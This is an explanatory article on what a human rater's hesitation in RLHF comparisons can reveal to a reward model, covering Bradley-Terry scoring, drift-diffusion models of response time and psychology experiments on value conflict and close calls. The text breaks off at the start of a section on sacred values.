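# Value conflict, missing knowledge or a hard task: what a human rater's hesitation can tell a reward model

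## What a rater's hesitation can mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems, mainly chatbots, on people's judgments of their outputs. It relies on most people's ability to say which of two answers is better, since nobody can write out a formula for a good answer. The people who compare the answers are called raters, or "annotators" in much of the technical literature. Some are paid by data companies, while others are ordinary users who choose between two replies in an app.

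A rater decides many comparisons quickly but hesitates over others, rereading both answers, changing a choice, reporting low confidence, or picking "cannot decide" where the form allows it. The cause may be a conflict in the rater's values, a gap in the rater's knowledge, or the effort the comparison takes, and these look much alike from the outside. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how raters read the answers they compare, calls it a difficult question whether disagreement among raters comes from differing opinions, low confidence or uneven quality of work.

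### From a comparison to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect human comparisons of answers and use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single number as its score. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that score highly. The reward model is usually a language model too, with a small added layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and answer into the score.

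A typical rating form shows two answers to the same prompt above a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Some early RLHF projects used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so the rater has to favor one answer. Lambert notes that developers have often reduced these ratings to a record of which answer won, which means that a rater who barely preferred A produces the same data as one who never doubted it.

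The usual rule for turning such records into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. If r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Only the gap between the two scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. During training, developers adjust the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising −log P(chosen over rejected), averaged over all comparisons. Suppose a hundred raters judge one pair and the model is free to give that pair any scores. The best-fitting gap is then the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater chooses A, which is about 2.2 if ninety raters choose A, 1.1 if seventy-five do, and zero if they split fifty-fifty. An even split therefore produces equal scores, and the training that follows treats the two answers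 as equally good.

The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for "equally good", so a rater's tie must be either dropped from the data or turned into a forced choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the missing outcome among the model's limitations, along with its reduction of every dimension of quality to a single number. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, reports that standard Bradley-Terry training often gives tied pairs sizeable score gaps. It adds an explicit probability of a tie, which draws those gaps back towards zero but doesn't explain why the rater could not choose.

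### One question about a medicine

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to stop taking a prescribed medicine. Answer A explains frankly how to do it. Answer B gives no instructions and urges the user to see their doctor first. Three raters hesitate over which answer is better.

One of them knows the medicine well, including what happens when people stop taking it. She thinks adults are entitled to straight answers about their own treatment, but she also thinks a chatbot should not make it easier to skip a medical check. The first belief favours A and the second favours B, and no further fact about the medicine would settle the matter for her. She has a *value conflict*, which means that she holds two values that favour different options.

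Another rater hesitates even though his values don't conflict. He wants the user to get frank instructions unless stopping suddenly is dangerous, in which case he wants the doctor involved, but he doesn't know whether it is dangerous. A pharmacist could quickly resolve his hesitation. This is *missing knowledge*, where a rater knows what he values but lacks a fact or skill he needs to tell which option serves it.

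The remaining rater sees longer versions of the answers. Each runs to a thousand words on the medicine's history, uses and side effects, and the two are identical except for one sentence two-thirds of the way down, where A tells the user how to stop and B tells the user to see a doctor. She knows the facts and what she wants, and would choose at once if she could find that sentence. This is *task difficulty*, effort that comes from length, wording, layout or unclear instructions. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement among raters, adds that people's answers also shift with the fineness of the rating scale, the order of the items and fatigue.

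Hesitation has other sources that an observer could easily mistake for one of these. In a *close call*, the options are worth nearly the same to the person. If two replies both recommend the doctor and one is slightly warmer in tone, a rater could toss a coin between them without regret. The torn rater would have regrets either way, because each choice gives up something she cares about. A rater can also be torn over a close call, when strong reasons on both sides happen to balance.

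A rater may also slow down out of extra care, perhaps because a supervisor has asked for fewer mistakes. A four-minute phone call during a comparison adds to the recorded time but has nothing to do with the answers. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) groups inattention and fatigue with lack of expertise and poor task design as label noise, which it defines as a mismatch between the label a rater reports and the rater's true internal judgment. This definition doesn't separate distracted raters from uninformed ones. It also assumes that each rater has a single true judgment, which a torn rater may not have formed yet.

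Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make this point against RLHF as a whole in *Position*. RLHF assumes that each rater holds a preference and that the rating form captures it, but people regularly answer questions on which they have no opinion. Survey researchers call such an answer a *non-attitude*. The simplest rival explanation for erratic ratings is inattention, but Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. Inattention therefore can't fully explain the inconsistencies, though this evidence doesn't show what else causes them.

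Observable behaviour is only a limited guide to why a rater hesitates. *Tracing How Annotators Think* suggests flagging raters who re-read repeatedly as possibly low in confidence, and those who read abnormally fast as possibly careless. Re-reading is a reasonable sign of doubt, but all three raters of the medicine question might well re-read.

### Conflict within a rater, disagreement between raters

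Hesitation happens inside one person, whereas *disagreement* means that different raters give different answers to the same item. If five of ten raters always put candour first on the medicine question and the other five always put caution first, the vote is five to five even though nobody hesitates. If all ten are torn, and each goes with whichever consideration is uppermost that afternoon, the vote may also be five to five. The Bradley-Terry model fits both votes with equal scores. The two groups differ in *response variance*, which is how unpredictable one person's answer remains to someone who knows about that person. It is near zero among the settled raters and as high as it can be among the torn ones.

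In at least one task, much of the disagreement seems to come from raters who have each settled on a different answer. For *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), raters judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and could tick more than one label. They ticked only one in 83% of responses. A single tick does not prove confidence, and candour and caution hardly matter in judging inference. Still, the pattern is a reason not to treat a split vote as a sign that individual raters were torn. Ghafouri and colleagues give an example closer to AI answers, where "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another, and each can apply that reading with perfect consistency.

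Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, propose treating disagreement as noise when it comes from lapses of attention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and as signal when it comes from people's beliefs and experience. This rule is sensible when raters disagree with one another, but it doesn't obviously cover a single rater who is torn, whose wavering comes from her values but looks like inconsistency in the data.

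The natural way to find such people is to ask them twice. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) tests this approach. Its premise is that an item is subjective if raters repeat their own answers but differ from one another, and ambiguous or difficult if they also contradict themselves. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled fifty contested items from each of four language tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. They repeated their earlier label 74.2% of the time, while pairs of different workers agreed 66.7% of the time. Two researchers then sorted items by hand as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their categories showed no reliable relation to the agreement figures. On two of the four tasks, the two researchers agreed with each other barely more often than expected by chance.

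The study is small, and because its items came from a pool with known disagreement, 74.2% probably understates how consistently people rate ordinary material. Even with a larger sample, repeating the questions would not distinguish a rater who is torn from one who is guessing about the danger, since both could change their answers from one fortnight to the next.

### Why the causes mix

The causes of a rater's hesitation can overlap, though the medicine example separates them by assumption. Suppose the rater who is torn between candour and caution knows little about the medicine. If she learned that stopping suddenly does no harm, she would have much less reason for caution; if she learned that it can cause seizures, she might have much less reason for candour. Her apparent value conflict depended on a fact she didn't know. A value conflict in the strict sense is one that remains once the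 rater knows the facts, and a rater partway through a batch of comparisons can seldom say whether hers would remain.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024) give a simple example of the same confusion in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. Two people watch a robot on a grid, and both want it to reach a treasure quickly. One thinks the left edge is a dead end and prefers a path that avoids it, even if it takes twice as many steps. The other thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, and prefers the move to the left. An observer who assumes that both know the true layout would conclude that one of them values the left edge for its own sake.

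Marklund and Van Roy score a path as the reward collected along it plus the future reward the person expects from the point where it ends, or Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T), with states s and actions a. Here r represents the person's goals and V represents their beliefs about what comes next. The theorem assumes that some reward function expresses what the person wants, and that the person ranks unfinished paths by the futures they imagine following. Under these assumptions, any r and V that together fit the person's preferences between paths have the right goals in r, even if the beliefs in V are false. A rich enough set of choices can therefore distinguish goals from beliefs in principle, but one choice between answers A and B reveals at most which total was higher. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) makes a similar point about small samples: when a person may hold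 false beliefs, a few choices often fail to identify a single set of preferences, and treating those beliefs as random error can lead to a mistaken conclusion about what the person wants.

A hard task can also make a rater look torn between values. If the guidelines ask for the more "helpful" answer without explaining whether frankness or safety counts for more, a rater whose values are settled can still hesitate between two readings of the instructions. A clearer sentence in the guidelines would resolve her hesitation. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, warn more generally that annotation problems that look the same in the labels often need different fixes.

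Medical researchers have tried to measure some of these causes side by side. According to the review *Shared decision-making in healthcare in mainland China*, the Ottawa Decision Support Framework, a scheme for helping patients choose treatments, treats inadequate knowledge, unclear values and complex features of the decision as separate needs. In a related questionnaire, the Decisional Conflict Scale, patients report whether they feel informed and, separately, whether they are clear about what matters to them. The scale counts uncertainty of any origin as "conflict", and high totals are associated with delayed decisions. *Item response theory analysis and properties of decisional conflict scales* (Pozzar, Berry and Hong, 2019) examined the answers of 473 men with early prostate cancer who had not begun treatment. The four parts of the scale correlated with one another at between 0.44 and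 0.71, so scores on one part account for roughly a fifth to a half of the variation in another. Perhaps men who lack facts cannot yet tell what they value, or perhaps a general unease affects all their answers. The correlations don't show which explanation is right, but they do suggest that asking people why they are unsure will not sort them into clearly separate groups.

### The test the evidence must meet

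A researcher who wants to show why a judgment was slow or unsure needs a sign that appears only with that cause, or an intervention that removes only the hesitation it produces. A long response time alone can't identify the cause, because every rater in the medicine example takes longer. Interventions look more promising. The entries below are predictions from the definitions, not findings.

| Intervention | Rater torn between candour and caution | Rater who lacks the fact | Rater with two long texts |
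|---|---|---|---|
| State whether stopping suddenly is dangerous | Still hesitates | Chooses | Still hesitates |
| Tell raters to put safety first where it clashes with frankness | Chooses | Still hesitates | Still hesitates |
| Highlight the sentence that differs | Still hesitates | Still hesitates | Chooses |

Even these could misclassify some raters. A rater who does not know whether stopping is dangerous may take the safety rule as permission to pick B and move on, and an experimenter would then wrongly count him as torn between values.

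Psychologists have long dealt with this problem, and their ideal is selective influence, where each experimental change alters only one quantity in a model of the decision. In the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as noisy evidence building up to a threshold, instructions to be careful should move only the threshold, and harder items should slow only the build-up. *Support for the Time-Varying Drift Rate Model of Perceptual Discrimination* and *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* both describe repeated violations. For example, telling people to hurry has lowered the estimated rate at which they gather evidence as well as the threshold. Those experiments used tasks such as telling colours apart or recognising items seen before, where the experimenter knows the right answer and can set the difficulty in advance. Researchers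 don't have that control when a rater is weighing candour against caution.

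## Models of decision time: why one slow answer fits several causes

The drift-diffusion model predicts both which option a person will choose and how long the choice will take. The psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed it in 1978 for decisions that rely on memory, and researchers later applied it to judgments of what people see and to choices between things they like. Under this model, a slow answer can have several causes, and more data can distinguish only some of them. This limits what developers can infer from the time a rater takes on each comparison, even though rating software can record it easily.

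### Evidence, thresholds and reading time

In the model, a decision is a running total of evidence. On the medicine question, the total starts at zero, rises when a thought favours answer A, and falls when a thought favours B. The *drift*, v, is the total's average change per unit of time. It is positive if the rater's considerations favour A on balance, negative if they favour B, and close to zero if they nearly cancel. The total also fluctuates randomly because attention and memory vary. With "unit noise", these random movements have a variance of one per unit of time.

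The rater answers A if the total first reaches an upper *threshold* at +a, and B if it first reaches a lower one at −a. A larger a means the rater wants more evidence before answering. Reading the texts and clicking a button also take time, and psychologists add this *non-decision time* to the time the total takes to reach a threshold.

In symbols, the evidence at time t is E(t) = vt + B(t), where B(t) is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the two formulas that matter here:

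P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from 0 towards 1 as av grows. If v is exactly zero, the rater picks A with probability one half and takes a² units of time on average to decide.

The formula for mean decision time follows from the one for choice. When the rater answers, the evidence is +a with probability P(A) and −a otherwise, so its average is a × (2P(A) − 1), which equals a × tanh(av). The noise averages out to zero, so the average evidence also equals the drift, v, multiplied by the mean decision time. Dividing by v gives a mean decision time of (a/v) × tanh(av).

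The formula for choice is the Bradley-Terry model with a score gap of 2av. Economists call this the logit model, and Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) point out in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* that the drift-diffusion model reduces to it when response times are ignored. Choices alone therefore reveal only the product of drift and threshold. A rater with a drift of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.5 chooses A exactly as often as one with a drift of 0.2 and a threshold of 1, but takes a quarter of the time on average. Response times add information, but not necessarily about why the drift is weak.

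### Four raters with the same average time

The torn rater from the medicine question believes in both frankness and caution. Her belief in frankness pushes the evidence towards A at a rate of 2 per unit of time, and her belief in caution pushes it towards B at 1.8, so the drift is 0.2 towards A. The rater who lacks the fact has no such conflict, but he vaguely remembers that the medicine is mild, and this faint signal in favour of A also gives a drift of 0.2.

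The rater with the two long texts knows what she wants and has a drift of 1. She needs 0.23 units of time to find the sentence that differs and another 0.76 to decide. A fourth rater has short texts and the same drift, but his supervisor has asked for fewer mistakes, so he sets his threshold at 1.19 instead of 1.

| Rater | Drift v | Threshold a | Extra reading | Chooses A | Mean time | Standard deviation of time |
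|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torn between frankness and caution | 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 60% | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Lacks the fact | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 60% | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Two long texts | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 88% | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Extra careful | 1 | 1.19 | 0 | 92% | 0.99 | 0.74 |

The standard deviations come from the model's formula for the variance of decision time, (a/v³) × (tanh(av) − av/cosh²(av)). They are large compared with the mean, so one slow answer gives a developer hardly any reason to favour either explanation. The torn rater takes more than two units, about double her average, in roughly 10% of comparisons, and the rater with long texts does so in 6% to 7%.

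Repeated choices on similar pairs help distinguish a rater slowed by long texts from one who is torn. Over twenty comparisons, the rater with long texts would choose A about eighteen times and the torn rater about twelve. The times of the rater with long texts would also never fall below 0.23, however obvious the choice. The careful rater is harder to tell from the one with long texts, because their rates of choosing A, 92% and 88%, are so close that separating them reliably from their choices alone would take around a thousand choices from each. The spread of their times helps, since a higher threshold stretches the whole distribution, whereas a fixed reading time only shifts it.

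Repeating the comparison would not help us distinguish the torn rater from the one who lacks the fact. In the model, everything observable about a choice and its timing depends on the drift, the threshold and the non-decision time. These two raters share all three, so their response times and reversals follow the same distributions. Even from a perfect estimate of the drift, 0.2, we could not tell whether strong opposing considerations had mostly cancelled out or the rater had only a weak clue. A close call could also produce a drift of 0.2.

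These drifts are illustrative assumptions. *Can monetary incentives overturn fairness-based decisions?* (2023) offers some experimental support for the idea that opposing considerations subtract. Evidence was estimated to build up faster when money and fairness favoured the same choice than when they conflicted, with a posterior probability of 99.5%. Treating the reading load as a fixed delay is more doubtful. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often use a constant non-decision time for images, but that with language it may depend on the text. Bad wording could also weaken the evidence a rater draws from each sentence, which would lower her drift. If her drift fell to 0.2, she would become a third rater with the same pattern of choices and times as the torn one.

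### Changing one thing at a time

Supplying the missing fact, or telling raters how to weigh the two values, should distinguish the torn rater from the uninformed one, and the model predicts how much their drifts will differ. Suppose both learn that stopping the medicine suddenly is harmless, and suppose this doesn't alter the torn rater's two considerations, as the strict definition of a value conflict requires. The uninformed rater's drift might rise to 2, while the torn rater's stays the same. In a separate test, both read an instruction to give caution half its usual weight. The torn rater's drift becomes 2 − 0.9 = 1.1, and the uninformed rater's doesn't change.

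| Change | Torn rater: chooses A, mean time | Uninformed rater: chooses A, mean time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60%, 0.99 | 60%, 0.99 |
| Both learn that stopping is harmless | 60%, 0.99 | 98%, 0.48 |
| Both give caution half its weight | 90%, 0.73 | 60%, 0.99 |
| Both double their threshold | 69%, 3.80 | 69%, 3.80 |

If the fact had been that stopping is dangerous, the uninformed rater's drift might have become −2, and he would have chosen B 98% of the time. An experimenter should therefore look for faster and more consistent answers, whether they favour A or B.

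Doubling the threshold means both raters take much more care. It nearly quadruples their time and makes them more consistent, but it affects them equally, so it can't show why either was hesitating. It also doubles the score gap that a Bradley-Terry model would infer from each of them, from 0.4 to 0.8, although neither has changed their view of the answers.

Wang and Zaman (2016), in *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data*, found what looks like the opposite change, a lower threshold, among unsupervised online workers. Participants chose which they preferred from pairs of items such as mathematicians, films or musicians. The 42 students, supervised by a researcher, took 3.18 seconds on average, while the 164 online workers took 2.11. Students chose the less popular item in a pair 21% of the time and online workers 30%, where random choice would give 50%. A lower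 threshold would make answers both faster and less consistent. But the percentages combine choices from different people, so the online workers' higher figure could partly reflect more varied tastes.

Such differences matter to anyone who pools response times from many raters. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes a way to pool them that assumes all raters share one threshold, though it acknowledges that caution may vary between people or over time.

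The interventions can also have side effects. An instruction about caution might prompt the uninformed rater to stop worrying and answer sooner. If his threshold fell from 1 to 0.86, his mean time would drop to 0.73, the same as the torn rater's after she gave caution less weight. An experimenter who looked only at time might then conclude that he had been torn too. The raters' choices would show that this was wrong, because he would still pick A only 59% of the time, while she picked it 90% of the time. The experimenter therefore needs to measure both time and choices, before and after the change.

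In their review of decision research, *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, Spiliopoulos and Ortmann (2017) write that many different decision processes could produce the same behaviour, and they consider it difficult to identify the right one even with response times. They recommend varying time pressure and task difficulty together in experiments, and collecting other data such as people's stated beliefs or the information they look up.

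### Adding uncertainty about value

The basic model gives every pair of options the same amount of noise. This seems wrong for a rater who knows exactly what one answer is worth and is guessing about the other. If ignorance had its own effect on the noise, it might change decision times in a way that value conflict doesn't.

Lee and Usher (2021), in *Value Certainty in Drift-Diffusion Models of Preferential Choice*, tested several ways of adding value certainty to these models. They used four earlier experiments in which people rated snack foods, said how sure they were of each rating, and then chose between pairs of the snacks. People who were surer of their ratings chose faster and more consistently, as did people who were surer about the better snack than about the worse one.

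Uncertainty slows decisions, but modelling it as added noise, the most natural approach, predicts that it speeds them up. If not knowing the fact doubled the variance of the uninformed rater's noise, he would be less consistent, as expected, choosing A 55% of the time. But he would also decide twice as fast, in 0.50 units, because larger random swings carry the total to a threshold sooner. Lee and Usher found that letting the thresholds shrink over time doesn't fix this.

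They also tried a model in which uncertainty raises the threshold. It correctly predicts that unsure people choose more slowly, but it also predicts that they choose more consistently, which contradicts the data. A model in which uncertainty raises both the noise and the threshold correctly predicts slower and less consistent choices, but it can't explain why it matters which of the two snacks a person is surer about.

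The version that fitted best puts certainty into the drift:

v = d × (μ_A/σ_A − μ_B/σ_B)

Here μ is the value a person puts on an option, σ is their uncertainty about that value, and d is a constant for each person. Lee and Usher estimated that this model best described 52% of participants and the classic model 26%, with the rest split among four other versions.

For the medicine question, the better-fitting model still does not distinguish the two raters. Let d be 1, and suppose the torn rater values A at 1.2 and B at 1.0, with an uncertainty of 1 about each. Her drift is 0.2. Suppose the uninformed rater values A at 1.6 and B at 1.2, with an uncertainty of 2 about each. His drift is 0.8 − 0.6, also 0.2. Their choices and decision times match as before, and only their ratings of value and certainty distinguish them.

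Those ratings could be worth collecting for another reason. Suppose a rater values A at 1.2 and B at 1.0, with an uncertainty of 2 for A and 1 for B. The drift is now 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, and he picks B 69% of the time although he rates A more highly. Someone who saw only his choices would conclude that he values caution, when much of the pattern came from his not knowing how risky answer A was.

The formula is awkward to apply to AI answers because it requires a rating scale with a meaningful zero, and the usual scales for comparing answers only measure which one is better. Adding ten points to both values would leave a Bradley-Terry prediction unchanged, but it would move the drift in this formula from −0.4 to −5.4.

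Lee and Usher tested whether their fitting procedure could identify the correct model by simulating participants under each of their six models. With ideal ratings, spread evenly over the scale, it nearly always picked the right one, except that it confused two mathematically similar versions. With the ratings people had actually given, it was right 52.5% of the time on average, which is well above the 16.7% expected from guessing but too low to tell with any confidence which model describes an individual rater.

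A slow answer can fit several causes partly because different settings of the model can predict the same choices and decision times. Multiplying the drift by some number has the same effect as dividing the threshold by that number and the noise variance by its square. Parameter estimates can also be unreliable. When Lee and Usher allowed the effect of uncertainty to be nonlinear by adding an exponent to σ, their procedure often overestimated the exponent because each person had made so few choices.

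A larger obstacle here is that a low certainty rating doesn't show what the person is uncertain about. The torn rater may say she is unsure of answer A's worth because it depends on how much weight she gives to frankness. Lee and Coricelli (2020), in *An Empirical Test of the Role of Value Certainty in Decision Making*, also measured certainty indirectly, by whether people gave an option the same rating when they rated it again. As with repeated comparisons, a torn rater could be as inconsistent as a guesser.

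Asking raters how sure they are about each consideration separately looks more promising. A rater with a pure value conflict should be sure that A is franker and that B is safer, while a rater who lacks the fact should be unsure about safety. Lee and Hare (2023), in *Value certainty and choice confidence are multidimensional constructs that guide decision-making*, collected similar ratings for snacks. In one experiment, 107 people rated each snack's pleasure and nutrition, said how sure they were of each rating, and then made fifty choices. Certainty about the separate attributes was related to people's confidence in their choices, but none of the certainty measures was significantly related to response time. If raters of AI answers behave similarly, a developer would learn more from certainty ratings and stated confidence than from response times.

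Even the link between overall certainty and speed is less secure than the earlier snack studies suggested. *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets* (2025) examined choices among three options. Greater certainty was associated with greater confidence, but its link with speed fell just short of statistical significance, and its link with consistency was not significant.

### Weighing considerations separately

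Another family of models keeps the considerations apart instead of giving each option a single value. In the multi-attribute drift-diffusion model, each attribute supplies its own stream of evidence. For the medicine question, the drift becomes

v = w_f × (f_A − f_B) + w_s × (s_A − s_B)

where f and s are an answer's frankness and safety, and w_f and w_s are the weights a rater gives them. The torn rater's two terms are +2 and −1.8. This describes her situation better than a bare 0.2, but the streams add up before they reach a threshold, so on a single pair the predictions are the same as before. An analyst needs ratings of both attributes and many different pairs to estimate the weights. Once those are known, the analyst can calculate how strongly the two attributes oppose each other on any given pair.

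Lee and Holyoak (2021), in *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations*, call this opposition *attribute disparity* and define it to be independent of the difference in overall value. In their example, one pair of options scores (90, 30) and (20, 80) on two equally important attributes, and another pair scores (65, 55) and (45, 55). The options average 60 and 50 in both pairs, but disparity, measured as the distance between the options along a line of equal value, is about 85 for the first pair and 14 for the second.

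Lee and Holyoak predicted that the pair with more opposition would take less time, because a strong advantage attracts attention and because people revise their opinions of the options as they deliberate, which makes the choice easier. Later snack studies, including Lee and Hare's, have also linked high disparity to faster choices. If this carried over to AI answers, the torn rater might be quicker than her drift of 0.2 implies, and long response times would be an especially poor way to look for value conflicts. But it may not carry over, because pleasure and nutrition are easier to trade off than candour and someone's safety.

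Timing can break the tie in the model if the considerations arrive one after another. *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* (Lee and Pezzulo, 2026) describes a start-time version in which an attribute contributes nothing until a certain moment. In its example, someone choosing between a chocolate bar and an orange thinks first about taste, finds that it doesn't settle the matter, and then considers health.

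Suppose the torn rater thinks of frankness at once and of caution a quarter of a time unit later. Her drift starts at 2 and drops to 0.2 when she thinks of caution. She answers before that point in about 24% of comparisons, and 98% of those answers are A. Among her slowest answers, the share of A falls towards 60%. Overall, she chooses A 79% of the time and takes 0.79 time units. The uninformed rater, whose signal is weak but steady, chooses A 60% of the time whether he answers quickly or slowly.

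A developer could look for this pattern by sorting a rater's answers by speed, but value conflict isn't its only cause. A rater who leans towards frank answers before reading anything would also mostly choose A when answering fast. So might an uninformed rater who later remembers something that weakens their first impression of the medicine. Echenique and colleagues describe extensions with random starting points, which psychologists introduced because errors are often faster than correct answers in hard tasks. They also describe a version in which the drift changes with where a person is looking. That version requires eye-tracking, and even then the torn and the uninformed rater might both keep looking back and forth between the answers.

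People seem to start weighing different attributes at different times. Sullivan and Huettel (2021), in *Healthful choices depend on the latency and rate of information accumulation*, fitted a start-time model to food choices and found that taste and health influenced both the strength of the evidence and when it began to count. In *Attribute latencies causally shape intertemporal decisions* (2024), 126 people chose between smaller rewards soon and larger rewards later. The researchers used half of the trials without a time limit to estimate the gap between when each person began weighing the amount and when they began weighing the date. This gap correlated at 0.90 with how often the person chose the larger, later reward in the other half. It therefore appears to be stable and measurable, at least when each option consists of an amount and a date, but an AI answer doesn't present candour and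 caution as two separate numbers.

Coarse summaries of the data can fail to distinguish a model in which attributes enter the decision together from one in which they enter in turn. Lee and Pezzulo fitted both versions to 457 people's snack choices and then simulated new choices with each. In both, the simulated choices agreed with people's earlier ratings 56% of the time on hard pairs and 84% on easy ones, and the two versions' average decision times were within a tenth of a second of each other. The real participants were more consistent, at 76% and 93%, so neither version reproduced their behaviour closely. Lee and Pezzulo were trying to explain why preferences shift after a choice, and they did not formally test which version fits better.

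Some people may decide on the most important attribute that distinguishes the options and ignore the rest, a strategy psychologists call "take the best". In *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions* (2026), people who appeared to use this strategy were slower and less confident when weighing all the attributes would have led to the opposite choice. This looks like an effect of conflict. But another possibility, raised in the paper, is that the attribute they relied on gave weaker evidence on those trials, which would have slowed them even if no other attribute had opposed it.

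## Laboratory experiments on conflict, close calls and missing information

Dual-process theory holds that people have a quick, automatic way of thinking and a slower, effortful one, so psychologists have often treated fast choices as instinctive and slow ones as reasoned. On this view, if people give money away quickly and keep it slowly, they are generous by instinct and have to deliberate to be selfish. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, offer the simpler explanation that people choose slowly when they value two options about equally. Whichever kind of choice an experiment makes easy will therefore look instinctive.

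### How the options decide which choice is faster

Their first data set came from 25 people who each made 70 choices between two ways of dividing money with a stranger. One division always left the chooser with more and the stranger with less. People who mostly chose one kind of division, whether selfish or generous, were slower when they chose the other. Those who chose each about equally often showed almost no difference. Across the whole group, people typically took 2.82 seconds to choose the selfish division and 3.10 to choose the generous one. That difference was statistically significant, but it need not reflect a selfish instinct, because people also chose the selfish division more often, 64% of the time.

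To control for strength of preference, Krajbich and colleagues estimated how much each person cared about the stranger's payoff. When the chooser gets more than the stranger, their model values a division at

x − β(x − y)

where x is the chooser's payoff, y is the stranger's, and β is how much the chooser minds being ahead. Suppose one division gives the chooser 10 and the stranger 2, and the other gives them 8 and 6. With a β of 0, the divisions are worth 10 and 8, and the selfish choice is easy. With a β of 0.3, they are worth 7.6 and 7.4, which is a close call. With a β of 0.6, they are worth 5.2 and 6.8, and the generous choice is easy. Once the analysis took account of this gap, there was no significant difference in speed between selfish and generous choices (p = 0.38), although a sample of 25 people could easily hide a small one.

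The second data set concerned patience. Forty-one people chose 216 times between $25 at once and an equal or larger sum, up to $54, after a delay of 7 to 200 days. They took the immediate money 53% of the time, and their speed didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of choice. Krajbich and colleagues then looked only at 140 trials in which they expected the immediate money to be attractive. People took it in 68% of these, and impatient choices were significantly faster, at 1.15 seconds compared with 1.26 for patient ones. To control for the gap in value between the options, the researchers used a standard formula that values x dollars in t days at x/(1 + kt), where k measures the person's impatience. If k is 0.01, for example, $50 in 100 days is worth $25 now. When the gaps in value were equal, the speed difference disappeared again (p = 0.81).

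Selecting trials had produced a speed difference. Krajbich and colleagues set out to reverse one by changing the options in a game that other researchers had used to argue that cooperation is intuitive. Four people each receive 40 units of money and decide how many to put into a common pot. Every unit in the pot pays each player a fixed amount, which was 0.5 units in the original study. The new experiment also tried 0.3, which makes contributing expensive, and 0.9, which makes it cheap. The 175 participants in the analysis played all three versions.

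| Payment to each member per unit contributed | Average contribution | Faster half of participants | Slower half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

Fast participants looked selfish when contributing was expensive and generous when it was cheap. The difference at 0.5 could be chance (p = 0.12), and the link between speed and generosity at 0.9 was weak (correlation of −0.15). Even so, if people had a fixed instinct for cooperation, the fast participants would have been more generous in all three versions.

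A developer who found that raters pick cautious answers faster than frank ones could easily misread the result, because the batch might simply contain many pairs in which the cautious answer is plainly better. The developer could detect this by controlling for strength of preference, but that would not identify the torn rater. Krajbich and colleagues compared selfish with generous choices at the same gap in value. They did not compare a small gap between two important considerations with an equally small gap between two trivial ones, which is the comparison needed to distinguish a torn rater from one who faces an ordinary close call.

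In *Rethinking fast and slow*, a commentary on the article, Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) accept that speed alone can't show whether a response is intuitive, but object that many dual-process theorists never claimed it could. Some of their theories predict instead that people slow down when two lines of thought conflict, whichever answer they give. In one well-known task, people learn that Paul belongs to a group that is 99.5% nurses, then read a description that makes him sound like a doctor. People who answered "doctor" took about five seconds longer when the numbers contradicted the description than when both supported the same answer. People who went with the numbers were also slower under conflict.

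Pennycook and colleagues concede that a model with a single process can also explain this delay. They think it has more trouble explaining why, when the group is less lopsided, say 700 to 300, the delay shrinks for people who go with the description, while people who go with the numbers take as long as before. Their explanation is that some people who go with the description never notice the conflict, especially when the numbers are less striking, whereas everyone who goes with the numbers has to overcome the same vivid description. If they are right, response times are more informative when researchers analyze them separately for each answer and vary one source of conflict at a time.

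However, Paul's job is a question of fact, not values. A rater who has read that a medicine is mild but half remembers a warning about it could slow down for the same reason. So even when response times show signs of conflict, the conflict may not be between values.

### Sacred values and the feeling of a hard choice

A value conflict might still feel different from other hard judgments. Psychologists call a value *sacred* if a person refuses to trade it for ordinary goods such as money. A trade-off between two sacred values is *tragic*, one between a sacred value and an ordinary one is *taboo*, and one between two ordinary values is *routine*.

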